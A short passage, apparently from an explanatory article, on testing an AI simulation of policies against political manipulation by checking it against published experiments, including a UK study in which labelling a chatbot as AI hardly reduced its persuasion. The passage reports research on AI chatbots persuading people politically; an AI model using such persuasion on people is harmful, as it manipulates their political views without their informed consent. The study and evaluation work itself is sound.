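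Researchers could check simulated effects against experiments that have already tested the same policies. Publishers' disclosure of AI use appeared in half of the final sets for political manipulation, but in the UK chatbot experiment, labelling the speaker as AI hardly reduced persuasion. The settings differ, so this doesn't refute the simulation. A fair test would ask the model to predict which interventions worked in 30 such experiments published after its training data ended. If it did no better than a member of the public, funders should ignore its ratings of harm.
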